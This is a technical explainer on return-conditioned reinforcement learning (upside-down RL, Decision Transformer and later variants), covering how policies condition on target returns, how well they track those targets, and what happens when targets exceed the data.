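# Target returns as goals: does asking Decision Transformer or upside-down reinforcement learning for a score steer behaviour?

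## How does a policy come to take a target return as its input?

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program learns to act from a numerical score. The program, or *agent*, observes the *state* of its environment (the angles of a robot's joints, the picture on a game screen), chooses an *action*, and receives a *reward*, a number that may be negative. One run from start to end, such as a game of Pong, is an *episode*. The *return* is the total reward over the episode, or from a given step to its end. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest average return (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

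A return-conditioned policy takes two inputs, the state and a *target return*, which is a number the user enters. It produces the actions that went with that return in the training data. A user who wants a strong chess player enters a high score, and one who wants an easy opponent for a child enters a low one. Two methods made the idea popular, upside-down reinforcement learning in 2019 and Decision Transformer in 2021. Both train the policy by supervised learning, which means fitting a function to examples labelled with the right answers. The methods are attractive because one network can learn many levels of performance, and the user can select one with a single number. Whether changing the number has the effect a user would expect depends largely on how the training works.

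### From predicting returns to taking them as input

Most earlier methods relied on a *value function*, a learned estimate of the average return that follows a state or an action. An agent with a good estimate can simply take the action with the highest value, but good estimates are harder to get. Q-learning and its relatives update each estimate from other estimates by the same network, so the training targets shift as the network changes, and training can become unstable with large networks and old data. Supervised learning avoids this, but it needs correct answers to learn from, and a reward shows only how well an action worked out, not which action would have been best. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, quote a 2004 judgement by the computer scientists Barto and Dietterich that in general there is no way to turn a reinforcement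 learning problem into a supervised learning problem.

*Behaviour cloning* is a form of imitation that trains a policy to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. It ignores rewards, so it reproduces whatever mix of good and bad actions the recordings contain. The person, program or mixture of programs that produced the recordings is called the *behaviour policy*. Cloning is a natural baseline for *offline reinforcement learning*, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define as learning from a fixed set of data a policy that will earn as much reward as possible when it acts.

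Behaviour cloning can be steered because even a mediocre episode shows exactly how to get the score it got, though it is a poor example of how to score well (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019, *Reward-Conditioned Policies*). Once each recorded action is labelled with the return that followed it, every episode becomes correct training data for some target, so nobody has to sort the good episodes from the bad.

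Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, reached the same idea independently and presented it as a reversal. A value function maps a state and an action to a return, whereas what Srivastava and colleagues call a *behaviour function* maps a state and a return to an action. The behaviour function's command consists of the desired return and the *horizon*, the number of steps in which to collect it.

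The reversal is not quite symmetrical. A value function outputs an average over many possible futures, but during training a behaviour function takes as input the total reward received in one particular stretch of experience, which depends partly on luck.

Written out, the behaviour function is a conditional probability:

B(a, s, r, h) = P(the first action was a | the state was s and the next h steps paid exactly r)

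With discrete states and actions, one can estimate the policy by counting. Among recorded segments that start in state s, last h steps and have a total reward of r, the share that begin with action a is the estimated probability of choosing a.

### A table of commands

Srivastava and colleagues illustrate this with an environment of four states and no chance events. In state s0 the agent can take action a1, which pays 2 and leads to s1, or action a2, which pays 1 and leads to s2, where the episode ends. From s1 the only move is a3, which pays −1 and ends the episode in s3. Episodes start in s0 or s1, so only three different ones exist, and counting over them gives the whole behaviour function:

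| State | Desired return | Desired horizon | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 2 | 1 | a1 |
| s0 | 1 | 1 | a2 |
| s0 | 1 | 2 | a1 |
| s1 | −1 | 1 | a3 |

The third row comes from the two-step episode, whose rewards are 2 and then −1. It has the same desired return as the second row but a different action, because the horizon is different. In the first row, a user in s0 who asks for a return of 2 in one step gets it. The agent is then in s1, where the only available action gives a reward of −1, so the whole episode returns 1, no more than a2 would have. The first row records which action produced a return of 2 in one step. It does not account for rewards after the horizon, so it is not a guide to doing well in this environment.

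A command can match more than one action. If a2 also gave a reward of 2, the command "2 in one step" would fit one segment that began with a1 and one that began with a2, and the behaviour function would give each action a probability of one half. A command can also have no match, as with a return of 3, which has no row in the table. A lookup table gives no output for such commands, and in a large environment most commands would have no match. Srivastava and colleagues therefore train a neural network to approximate the table. The network is useful because it gives an output for every command, including those without a match in the data, but this also causes problems when the target lies above every recorded return.

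### Labelling in hindsight, acting by subtraction

The procedure makes each training example from two steps in a recorded episode. It adds up the rewards between them and counts the steps. The input is the state at the earlier step, the reward sum and the step count, and the correct output is the action the agent took at the earlier step. The agent may have been aiming at something different, since the procedure calculates the sum and count afterwards. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the recorded action given that input.

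The method gets many training examples from little experience, because every pair of steps in a trial yields one. Schmidhuber estimates that a single trial of 1,000 steps provides about half a million. Srivastava and colleagues used only the segments that run to the end of an episode. This discards most of the examples, but it suits tasks in which the total score is what matters, and the network has fewer kinds of command to learn.

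Their agent also collects its own data. It begins with random episodes, trains on them, acts on commands for returns somewhat higher than its past ones, and adds the new episodes to a store that keeps only the best so far. This skews training towards high returns. The researchers acknowledge that the trained agent may therefore not reliably follow commands for low returns, which were common only in the early data.

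When Srivastava and colleagues appended the command to the state in the same experiments, results varied so much between runs that they struggled to find good settings. Such a network can lower its training error while giving the command almost no weight, especially early on, when the recorded episodes are much alike. A low training error therefore does not guarantee that the command affects the actions. To fix this, the researchers had the command multiply signals inside the network, so that it would almost certainly affect the output. Kumar and colleagues did much the same and report substantially better results.

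At run time the user supplies a starting command, which consists of a desired return and a horizon. The network turns the current state and command into action probabilities, the agent draws an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The program then subtracts the reward from the desired return and one from the horizon, and the process repeats. The target minus the rewards received so far is called the *return-to-go*.

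The toy environment shows how the command is updated after each reward. Suppose the user asks, in s0, for a return of 1 in two steps. The table gives a1, which earns a reward of 2, so the command becomes a return of −1 in one step. For that command in s1, the table gives a3, whose reward of −1 is needed to bring the total down to the requested 1.

Negative rewards can also raise the return-to-go, because each reward is subtracted from it. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing with penalties along the way, this produced targets that could not be reached from any state in the environment. Srivastava and colleagues capped the return-to-go, during evaluation only, at an estimate of the highest achievable return.

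Some versions do not subtract the rewards received so far from the target. Kumar and colleagues label their training data with the return-to-go at each step but, in the variant that conditions on returns, draw one target at the start of an episode and hold it fixed. Srivastava and colleagues object that the policy then receives inputs unlike any it trained on. They give the example of an environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step. If episodes last ten steps, the training label at step eight is 3, but a fixed target is still 10, and the training data never pairs so late a state with so high a number. The objection seems sound, and later methods mostly subtract. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that subtracting also lets the agent react to the state and reward it received after a chance event. They offer this as a possible explanation for why mild randomness did little harm in their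 tests, but did not test it separately.

### Decision Transformer

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) recasts the method as sequence prediction. A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, takes a series of items called tokens and computes an output at each position from that token and the earlier ones. Decision Transformer uses episodes instead of text, and it learns offline, from episodes recorded in advance.

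1. Write each episode as a series of triples: return-to-go, state, action, then the next return-to-go, state, action, and so on to the end. The return-to-go takes the place of the reward because the actions have to depend on reward still to come, not on reward already paid.
2. Cut out a stretch of K steps, which makes 3K tokens. K was 20 for the three simulated walking and running robots, 5 for a short reaching task, 30 for most of the Atari video games and 50 for Pong.
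3. Turn each token into a vector, with a separate learned layer for each of the three kinds, and add a learned vector for the time step. The three tokens of one step share the same time vector.
4. At the position of each state token, predict the action. The order matters here. At that position the network has the current return-to-go and the current state, but not yet the action.
5. Compare the prediction with the recorded action, by squared error for continuous actions such as joint forces and by cross-entropy (a penalty on giving the recorded action a low probability) for discrete ones such as buttons. Average over the K steps and adjust the network.

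At run time the sequence starts with the target return and the first state. The network predicts an action and the agent carries it out. The program then appends that action, the previous return-to-go minus the reward, and the new state, and drops anything more than K steps old. This repeats until the episode ends. The user must choose the target as a raw score for each task. Chen and colleagues used 3,600 for the Hopper robot, 5,000 for Walker and 6,000 for HalfCheetah. They based the first two on expert performance but set the last at about half of it because the HalfCheetah recordings were comparatively weak.

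Decision Transformer differs from upside-down reinforcement learning in two ways. Its command omits the horizon, a simplification Schmidhuber had already allowed for tasks where only the total reward per episode matters. Its network also takes recent steps as input. Cutting the context length K to 1 lowered its Atari scores from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong, on a scale where 100 is the score of a professional human player. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the recent steps allow the network to identify which of the many policies in the data it is continuing. If so, the network can infer how well to play from the agent's recent moves as well as from the target return, and the two can conflict.

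Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on nine collections of robot data from D4RL, a standard benchmark for offline learning, where 100 is an expert's score. The paper reported an average of 63.9 for conservative Q-learning, a leading value-based method. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) reran conservative Q-learning on a corrected version of the data, and the method's scores on the same nine collections average about 81.

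Emmons and colleagues also tested how much of the machinery was necessary. They trained a plain network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, whose input was the current state with the average reward per step over the rest of the episode appended. It averaged about 72 on those nine collections, close behind the transformer. A small network and plain appending were therefore enough for these tasks, provided that the network was wide enough and the regularisation (a guard against memorising the data) suited the task. A small network may not be enough for every task, since Chen and colleagues had found that a simple one without memory did worse on Atari. In a simulated kitchen, the choice of input mattered far more than the size of the network. The same design scored 1.0 when it took a reward target and 54.0 when it took a description of the finished state.

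The run-time procedure has hardly changed since. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as a loop of setting a target return, conditioning the policy on it, acting, subtracting the reward from the target, and repeating.

### What the trained policy computes

Networks and data sets differ, but all these methods pull towards the same solution, which Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write down in one line. Let s be a state, a an action and g a return. Write β(a | s) for the probability that the behaviour policy takes a in s, and P for probabilities in the process that generated the data. Training maximises the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to each recorded action. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best it can do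 for any pair of s and g is to match the true frequencies: among all recorded steps with that state and that return, how often was the action a? So the trained policy π satisfies

π(a | s, g) = P(a | s, g)

By the definition of conditional probability, the right-hand side is the probability of a and g together, given s, divided by the probability of g given s. The probability of both together is in turn the probability of the action times the probability of the return after that action. Hence

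π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

The policy's probability for an action is how often the behaviour policy took that action in the state, multiplied by how often the target return followed the action, and divided by how often that return occurred from the state overall. The policy therefore reweights recorded behaviour. An action gains probability if the target return was more common after it than in general, and loses probability if it was less common. An action that the behaviour policy never took stays at zero, however good it might have been. The formula is undefined when the target return never occurred from that state, because the denominator is then zero.

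P(g | s, a) describes the returns that followed when the *behaviour policy* took the action and then continued to choose its own actions, so it does not forecast the return that the return-conditioned agent will get. Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the whole spread of returns after an action and not just the average, estimates the same quantity. Upside-down reinforcement learning learns no value function, but its policy's action probabilities still contain the information that a value function summarises.

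As an example of the formula, suppose that in some state the behaviour policy goes left 80% of the time and right 20%. After going left, it gets a return of 0 in 30% of episodes, 5 in 60% and 10 in 10%. After going right, it gets 10 in half of episodes and 20 in the other half. The returns can vary like this even in a deterministic environment, because the behaviour policy may choose different actions later in the episode.

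| Target return | Share of all episodes from this state | Policy goes left | Policy goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 48% | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 18% | 44% | 56% |
| 20 | 10% | 0% | 100% |

Going right is better on average, with a return of 15 against 4 for going left. But a user who enters 5 gets an agent that always goes left, because no episode that went right ended with 5. A user who enters 10 gets an agent that goes left nearly half the time. The target specifies an exact return, not a minimum or the highest possible return, so an episode that returned 20 doesn't serve as an example of how to get 10.

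Schmidhuber noticed the distinction and proposed a second kind of command, "more than this reward", with an input switch to mark which kind is in use. To train it, one labels a segment with half, three quarters or seven eighths of its actual reward and turns the switch on. In the case above, a policy conditioned on any return over 5 goes right 71% of the time, whereas the policy conditioned on exactly 5 never does. But it is still a reweighting of the recorded behaviour, and it goes left in more than a quarter of cases.

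If the policy only matches, whatever pressure there is towards high returns has to come from outside it. The derivation in Kumar and colleagues makes this explicit. They begin with an ordinary aim, to maximise the average return without straying too far from the behaviour that produced the data, and the solution splits into two parts. Given a return Z, the improved distribution over episodes is the same as the old one, so that part is pure imitation. The improvement lies entirely in the distribution of the returns one asks for:

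new P(Z) is proportional to old P(Z) × exp(Z / λ)

Here λ is a positive constant that sets how far the new behaviour may depart from the old. A smaller λ gives high returns more weight relative to low ones. The person or procedure that picks the target return does the optimising, and the network produces behaviour to match it.

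## Does the agent deliver the return it is asked for?

The *achieved return* is the return the agent collects, averaged over episodes. *Tracking* is how closely the achieved return follows the target return as the user varies the target. Benchmark tables rarely show tracking because they usually list one score per task, the achieved return for a single high target that the researchers chose. An agent that can play chess at any requested level from beginner to master would have the same entry in such a table as one that plays like a master whatever the target.

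In theory, the agent should collect exactly the return it is asked for if that return occurs in the data and chance plays no part. The formula in the previous section gives probability only to actions after which some recorded episode collected exactly the return-to-go. Each such action leads to a state from which some recorded episode collected exactly what remains, so the same holds at every step until the episode ends with nothing left to collect. A trained network only approximates this policy, so a sweep over targets shows how well the network has learned to use them. Chance adds further errors, which a later section covers.

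### Sweeps over the target

Srivastava and colleagues ran such a sweep on a trained LunarLander agent, averaging the obtained return over 100 episodes for each of a range of desired returns. Desired and obtained returns had a correlation of about 0.98. This is a good result for an agent whose later training consisted mostly of episodes near the maximum score, and it suggests that the network retained what it had learned from poor episodes early on. But a high correlation doesn't show that the agent obtains the return it is asked for, since an agent that always collected half of the desired return would have a correlation of exactly 1.

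Srivastava and colleagues also found an agent whose behaviour hardly depended on the command. They trained it on a version of LunarLander that pays the whole reward at the last step. It scored above 200, which counts as solving the task, for most desired returns, and its score fell only when the desired return was very low. Another agent, which differed only in its random seed, followed its commands closely. Both would count as successes in a benchmark table. Some other agents also failed to produce very low returns on command, as expected when only the best training episodes are kept. The researchers do not report what share of agents had this problem.

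Some of the failures may come from the test rather than the agent. A command in upside-down reinforcement learning also includes a horizon, and it is not obvious what horizon goes with a return of, say, 50 in LunarLander. The experiments reused the horizon from the end of training for every desired return, so some commands may have paired a return with a number of steps that never occurred together in the data. In TakeCover, where the player dodges fireballs and earns 1 for each step survived, the horizon could be set equal to the desired return. But no agent can reliably score below 200 in that game, because the first fireballs take time to arrive. Higher targets mostly made the scores more variable without raising the average.

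Chen and colleagues ran the sweep for Decision Transformer on Atari games and on recordings of three simulated robots. The robot recordings in D4RL come in three kinds, and the differences between them explain many of the results below:

- *Medium*: a million steps by one policy that scores about a third as much as an expert.
- *Medium-replay*: everything that an agent tried while it was learning to reach the medium level, so the episodes range from hopeless to decent.
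- *Medium-expert*: a million steps by the medium policy and a million by an expert.

The sweep used medium-replay data, where tracking the target should be easiest because the data contain examples of many skill levels. Target and achieved return were highly correlated on every task, but they matched almost exactly only on some, including Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. On Seaquest, when the target exceeded the best return in the data, the achieved return did too, which the next section discusses. Chen and colleagues plotted these results as curves and gave no error figures.

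### What a high score says about the number

Chen and colleagues also trained ordinary behaviour cloning, which has no return input, on the same recordings. The comparison shows how much the number adds to the top score. These are averages over HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, with an expert at 100:

| Recordings | Decision Transformer | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 61.4 | 61.4 |
| Medium-replay | 62.0 | 22.9 |
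| Medium-expert | 100.8 | 58.7 |

The target return is very useful when the recordings mix good and bad episodes, but useless when a single policy produced them all, because a higher target then has little to select from.

The same selection is possible without a target return. Chen and colleagues sorted the episodes by return and cloned only the best 10%. This averaged 56.7 across eight datasets, the medium and medium-replay sets for the three robots and a reaching task. Cloning everything averaged 39.5. They report an average of 56.1 for Decision Transformer, although the eight scores they list for it average 54.9. For a user who only wants the highest score, cloning the best 10% was therefore about as good as training Decision Transformer on all the data.

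Since cloning everything did much worse, the high target must have moved Decision Transformer towards the better episodes. But the comparison tests only one target return. A network that had learned just two modes, "good" and "bad", could match the filtered clone, and so could one that tracks every target in between. The filtered clone itself can't be steered, so a user who wants a different level of skill must train it again on a different slice of the data.

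Keeping only the best episodes fails when data is scarce. On Atari, where Chen and colleagues used 1% of the available recordings, cloning the best tenth scored 28.5 on Breakout and 2.5 on Pong, while Decision Transformer scored 267.5 and 106.1. The poor episodes were useful too, presumably because the network can still learn from them how the game works. Cloning everything with the same transformer scored 138.9 and 85.2, so the return input seems to have helped on these two games, though the Breakout scores varied widely between three training runs. It did not help on Qbert, where Decision Transformer scored 15.4 and cloning everything scored 17.3. Finding the right percentage of episodes to keep also requires trying several percentages in the environment, which offline learning rules out. Decision Transformer has a milder version of this problem, because the user must choose a target for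 each task.

### Why the number can lose its influence

A network can reach a low training error while giving the return almost no weight, because a single joint movement among hundreds barely changes the probability of any final return. The factor P(g | s, a) / P(g | s) in the formula for the trained policy is therefore close to 1 at most steps, and the best prediction is close to what the behaviour policy would have done. Over a whole episode, however, these small departures from the behaviour policy add up to the difference between a low return and a high one.

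Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, looked for this effect inside the network. A transformer combines its tokens through *attention*. For each token, it assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, and the weights sum to 1. Tanaka and colleagues trained Decision Transformer on medium-replay recordings of Ant, a four-legged robot, and examined the first layer's attention weights at the position where the network predicts the action. Most of the weight went to state tokens and very little to return tokens.

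They also plotted the return-to-go during an episode. The return-to-go would end near zero if the agent collected only the return requested. Instead it fell in a nearly straight line for every target and ended far below zero. The agent passed the target long before the end and kept collecting reward at about the same rate, even though its return-to-go input was by then negative.

The attention weights alone would be weak evidence, because a token with a small weight can still have a large influence if the values it contributes are large. The plot is more direct evidence, and so is the test of whether the achieved return tracks the requested return more closely when the requested return enters the network through a separate path.

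### A separate path for the return

The Return-Aligned Decision Transformer splits its input into one sequence of states and actions and another of returns-to-go. The network first applies ordinary attention within the state-action sequence and then brings in the returns in two ways.

The *sequence aligner* is another attention step, in which each state or action token takes information only from return tokens. The weights still sum to 1, but all of them now go to returns, so states cannot crowd them out. A learned scale then determines how strongly the result is added to the token. The *stepwise aligner* uses only the return-to-go from the same time step. It puts the token on a standard scale and then stretches and shifts it:

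new token = (1 + γ) × normalised token + β

A small network computes γ and β from the return-to-go. The return multiplies the other signals, so it affects them at every step, much as in the network of Srivastava and colleagues.

To test tracking, Tanaka and colleagues chose seven evenly spaced targets for each task, from near the bottom of the recorded returns to near the top (the worst and best 5% marked the ends). They ran 100 episodes per target for robots and 10 for Atari, with three training runs of each method, and measured the average absolute gap between target and achieved return. On their scale the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100. It helps to know what an agent would score if the number had no effect on it. An agent that always collected 50 would have an average error of 28.6, and any other constant return would do worse. These are the averages over four robots:

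| Recordings | Decision Transformer | Return-Aligned Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Medium-expert | 17.3 | 8.9 |
| Medium | 28.5 | 20.0 |

On the medium datasets, Decision Transformer matched its target return no better than an agent that always gets the same mid-range return. It did much better on medium-replay, with errors of 7.2 for HalfCheetah and 8.1 for Walker. This fits the 2021 sweep, in which it tracked the target almost perfectly for the same two robots on the same kind of data. That result does not carry over to less varied datasets.

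Overall, the new design cut the error by 44.6% on robots and 65.5% on Atari. (The paper's introduction gives 54.9% and 34.4%, which do not match its own tables.) The Atari figure is due in large part to Qbert, where Decision Transformer's error was 184.1 and varied enormously between runs, while the new design's was 40.7. On the other three games the error fell by about half. On HalfCheetah with medium recordings the error barely fell, from 36.9 to 36.3, and a constant return of 50 would have given a smaller error than either. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to the recorded returns, which are bunched so tightly that most of the seven targets have few examples.

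With Decision Transformer's error set to 1, the stepwise aligner alone reduced the error on medium-replay to between 0.19 and 0.59, depending on the robot, while the sequence aligner alone reduced it to between 0.32 and 0.93. For robots, then, most of the benefit came from the current return-to-go. On Atari the sequence aligner was at least as good as the stepwise aligner, most clearly on Pong, where their errors were 0.59 and 0.91 respectively.

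The new design tracked targets better and, when given a high target, still matched or beat Decision Transformer's published scores on the robots. The largest gain was on Hopper with medium recordings, from 67.6 to 93.7. Training took about 28% longer.

### Making higher targets mean better actions

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, work on the training objective instead. Their method, Q-ALIGN DT, penalises the network whenever a higher target leads to a worse action. It needs a judge of what is worse, so it brings back the value function that return-conditioned methods had set out to avoid, here called the *critic*. Training then works as follows:

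1. Take a stretch of a recorded episode and let the policy predict an action at each step, as usual.
2. Shift all the returns-to-go in the stretch by the same random amount δ, up or down, and let the policy predict again.
3. Compare the critic's estimates for the two actions. If δ was positive and the estimate fell, or δ was negative and the estimate rose, add the size of the change as a penalty. Otherwise add nothing.
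4. Add the penalty, with a chosen weight, to the ordinary error in predicting the recorded states and actions.

The penalty concerns only the order of the actions, so it doesn't require a target of 50 to produce a return of 50, and an agent could satisfy it by doing the same thing for every target. The imitation part of the training has to link each target to the right level of return. Yang and Zhang chose a penalty on order because a critic trained on fixed data often gives estimates on the wrong scale, and a policy trained to maximise those estimates could drift towards actions absent from the data.

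If the critic learned only from the actions the policy takes at the recorded returns, its values would stay close to the behaviour policy's. Yang and Zhang therefore train it on the actions the policy predicts when its returns-to-go are raised by a fixed amount, so that it also learns about good behaviour. On HalfCheetah with medium recordings, setting this amount to zero made the agent track its target return less closely, mostly at low targets. Raising it improved the top score but made tracking slightly worse.

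They tested targets spaced 100 units of raw reward apart, from the lowest to the highest return on the D4RL scale, and ran 30 episodes for each. They measured how closely the returns matched the targets by root mean squared error, which squares the gaps before averaging, so large gaps count more. The table shows this error alongside the average top score on the nine robot datasets.

| Method | Average top score | Tracking error |
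|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 |
| Decision ConvFormer | 82.2 | 17.9 |
| Return-Aligned Decision Transformer | not given for all nine | 18.6 |
| QT | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| QCS | 90.3 | 32.8 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 95.2 | 9.0 |

(Yang and Zhang list a higher score for Decision Transformer on one collection than Chen and colleagues did, which explains why the average is not the 74.7 of the previous section. Decision ConvFormer replaces attention with convolution, which combines only neighbouring steps.)

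QT and QCS show most clearly that an agent can score highly without tracking its target, as they have high top scores but the worst tracking in the table. Both train the policy partly to pick actions that the critic rates highly, whatever the target. On Walker with medium-expert recordings, QT had a tracking error of 63.7, the same as an agent that scored about 107 for every target. QT's top score there is 112.6. The agent apparently ran at close to full speed whatever target the user entered.

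Yang and Zhang's error figures partly reflect how high a model can score, because their targets extend far above most of the recorded returns in the medium collections. On HalfCheetah with medium recordings, Decision Transformer's top score is 42.6. If it matched every target up to that level and stayed there for all higher ones, its error would still be about 25, and its actual error was 29.2. Q-ALIGN DT's top score on the same data is 65.3, which gives a minimum error of about 12, and its actual error was 12.4. Most of the difference between the two errors therefore comes from the models' top scores. The medium-expert recordings give a cleaner comparison because they reach expert level. On HalfCheetah with those recordings, the error fell from 19.8 with Decision Transformer to 1.2 with Q-ALIGN DT, and almost all of that improvement is in tracking.

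Yang and Zhang's results are also an independent check on the Return-Aligned Decision Transformer. It tracked target returns more closely than Decision Transformer on eight of the nine collections, and more closely than Q-ALIGN DT on two, both Hopper. On the HalfCheetah medium-replay recordings, its error was 50.2 against Decision Transformer's 30.9, slightly worse than that of an agent that scored 10 for every target. Tanaka and colleagues had reported a very small error on the same recordings, but only for targets within the range of returns in the data, so the failure may lie at targets above that range.

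Part of Q-ALIGN DT's advantage comes from a small convolution layer that Yang and Zhang added to process the inputs to attention. Without it, the top scores hardly changed, but the average error rose from 9.1 to 12.8. That is still well below Decision Transformer's 21.4, so the penalty and the critic seem to account for most of the gain.

Yang and Zhang also offer a theoretical reason for the gain. Brandfonbrener and colleagues had proved that, under certain conditions, the shortfall below the target has an upper limit that grows with the fourth root of log |Π|, where |Π| is the number of policies the network could represent. Requiring higher targets to give better actions rules out many of those policies. With finitely many states, actions and targets, and some assumptions about how many actions share a value, this divides log |Π| by about log |A|, where |A| is the number of actions. Because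 of the fourth root, the effect is modest. With a thousand actions, the upper limit would fall by a factor of about 1.6, ignoring constants. Reducing the upper limit also doesn't guarantee a smaller shortfall.

Yang and Zhang also tested whether the target return can control running speed in HalfCheetah. The reward there is forward speed minus a penalty for effort, so a target return corresponds roughly to a speed. They took agents trained on the medium-expert recordings and had them run at specified speeds, a task the agents had not trained for. They converted each speed into a target return by linear interpolation and changed nothing else. Returns on this task are negative, and closer to zero is better. Q-ALIGN DT averaged −142.3, Decision Transformer −764.6 and QT −824.6. Methods trained on the speed task itself ranged from −273.6 to −38.6, and the best of them received a short expert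 demonstration of each speed as part of its input. An agent whose target return sets its speed can therefore do a task that an otherwise higher-scoring but unresponsive agent cannot.

### Is only the latest return-to-go needed?

Decision Transformer takes in the returns-to-go of all recent steps. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that all but the latest are redundant. For example, if the last three are 100, 97 and 92, the first two add only the fact that the last two rewards were 3 and 5. If those rewards depend only on states and actions, which the network already has in its input, they add nothing that helps predict the next action.

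Wang and colleagues acknowledge exceptions to this argument. Sometimes a reward provides information that the observations do not, as when two screens look nearly the same but the agent has just earned a large bonus in one of them. In that case they would add the reward to the observation instead of giving it its own token.

The Decoupled Decision Transformer feeds only states and actions to its transformer. The latest return-to-go then scales and shifts the transformer's output, from which the network predicts the action. Tanaka and colleagues' stepwise aligner uses the same operation, but here it happens only once. The input sequence is a third shorter than Decision Transformer's, which reduces computation. On the nine robot datasets, the average top score rose from 75.0 to 82.6. Nearly half of the total gain came from the Hopper medium dataset, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4. The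 two designs tied on the puzzle game 2048.

In a control experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the original design but blocked attention to all returns except the latest. The average top score rose by only about 0.4, so the redundant older returns were not the main problem. The new design's gain came from the way the latest return entered the network.

Wang and colleagues report only top scores and did not vary the target, so these results don't measure tracking. The stepwise aligner accounted for most of the improvement in tracking on robots, so the decoupled design plausibly tracks better too. But a method can raise the top score and make tracking worse, as QT did.

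A second paper by Wang, Liu and colleagues, *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), compares several places and ways to add the return outside the token sequence. Their design, SlimDT, can combine the return with each state before the transformer or with the transformer's output afterwards. It uses two tokens per step instead of three, which reduces the attention computation to about four ninths. Appending the raw number to the state worked poorly, as it had for Srivastava and colleagues, and the number had to be expanded into a longer vector first. The best place depended on the task. For the walking and running robots, adding the return after the transformer worked best, with the same stretching and shifting as before. For a simulated hand that uses a pen, a hammer and a door, adding it before the transformer generally worked best, with an attention step between returns and states.

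SlimDT was also designed to use less computation and reach a higher top score. On the medium-expert robot recordings, its three scores are identical to those of the Decoupled Decision Transformer. Both models come from the same group and have essentially the same design for these tasks, so SlimDT's scores do not count as a second confirmation.

### Commands that state a relation

All of these methods treat the target as an exact amount. A user often has a looser wish, such as "at least this much". Schmidhuber's "more than" switch, described in the previous section, was an early proposal of this kind. The formula changes only slightly. For a threshold g and a return R,

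π(a | s, R ≥ g) = β(a | s) × P(R ≥ g | s, a) / P(R ≥ g | s)

An episode that returned 20 is a correct example of both "at least 5" and "at least 20". One episode can therefore serve as an example for many commands, and a threshold that no episode matched exactly can still have many episodes above it.

The example from the previous section shows what such commands do. The behaviour policy went left 80% of the time, for returns of 0, 5 or 10, and right 20% of the time, for returns of 10 or 20. If the environment has no chance events and the network has learned the formula perfectly, the results are these:

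| Command | Goes right | Average achieved return |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 | 0% | 5 |
| At least 0 | 20% | 6.2 |
| At least 5 | 26% | 8.2 |
| More than 5 | 71% | 13.6 |
| At least 20 | 100% | 20 |

Every episode satisfies its command, but the achieved return can be well above the threshold. Measuring the distance between target and achieved return would therefore penalize the agent for doing what the user asked. The appropriate measure is the share of episodes that satisfy the command.

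Small changes in wording also matter. "At least 5" and "more than 5" differ only in whether they include the most common return in the data, yet the agent goes right about a quarter of the time with one and almost three quarters of the time with the other. At the lowest threshold every recorded episode qualifies, so the policy is plain behaviour cloning. A user who asked for "at least 0" to get a weak opponent would get one of average strength, and would instead need to ask for "at most" some return or for an exact return.

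## What happens when the target is higher than any return in the data?

For both exact targets and thresholds such as "at least 20", the formula for the trained policy is undefined when no recorded episode from the current state fulfils the command, because the denominator is then zero. A trained network still outputs an action, but training never corrected its output for such a target, so the action depends on how the network extrapolates from the lower returns in the data. Anyone who wants a good agent from mediocre recordings is relying on that extrapolation.

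### The Seaquest result

Early evidence that targets above the data can produce good play comes from Atari. Chen and colleagues gave Decision Transformer targets above the best return in the data on Seaquest, a submarine game, and took the result as a sign that it can sometimes extrapolate. In their benchmark, however, it scored 2.5 on Seaquest, on a scale where random play is 0 and a professional gamer is 100. In raw points, it averaged 1,129 and the gamer 42,055. An agent can beat the best of a poor set of recordings and still play very badly. Behaviour cloning, which has no return input, averaged 969, so the return input added only about 160 points. That is less than the spread of 189 that the paper gives for Decision Transformer's three training runs.

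It is also hard to tell how far the agent's scores exceeded those in the data. The benchmark target for Seaquest was 1,450, which Chen and colleagues describe as about five times the highest return in the data. That would put the highest recorded return near 290, yet plain cloning averaged 969, so the targets and the scores are probably in different units. The Qbert target was also about five times the recorded maximum, and Decision Transformer did slightly worse than cloning on that game.

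### Aiming a little higher during training

Upside-down reinforcement learning extrapolates on purpose, because its agent has to find better behaviour than it has shown so far. Srivastava and colleagues give the intuition with a ball. After hitting it a few times and watching how fast it goes, an agent should be able to infer that a higher speed takes a harder hit. Their procedure for choosing exploratory commands is simple:

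1. Take a fixed number of the best episodes so far.
2. Set the desired horizon to their average length.
3. Draw the desired return at random between M and M + S, where M is the mean of their returns and S is the standard deviation.

This way of choosing commands is cautious. If the selected episodes returned 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130, their mean M is 110 and their standard deviation S is about 14, so the commands lie between 110 and 124, below the best episode. Commands exceed the best return only when a few low returns among the selected episodes make S large. Much of the progress comes from randomness in the agent's actions, which makes some episodes return more than the command.

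The procedure also tolerates missed targets. If a command for 124 produces an episode worth 60, the agent has wasted one episode. The store of best episodes either drops it or keeps it with its true return of 60. Even so, Srivastava and colleagues warn that a poor choice of exploratory commands can slow or stall learning.

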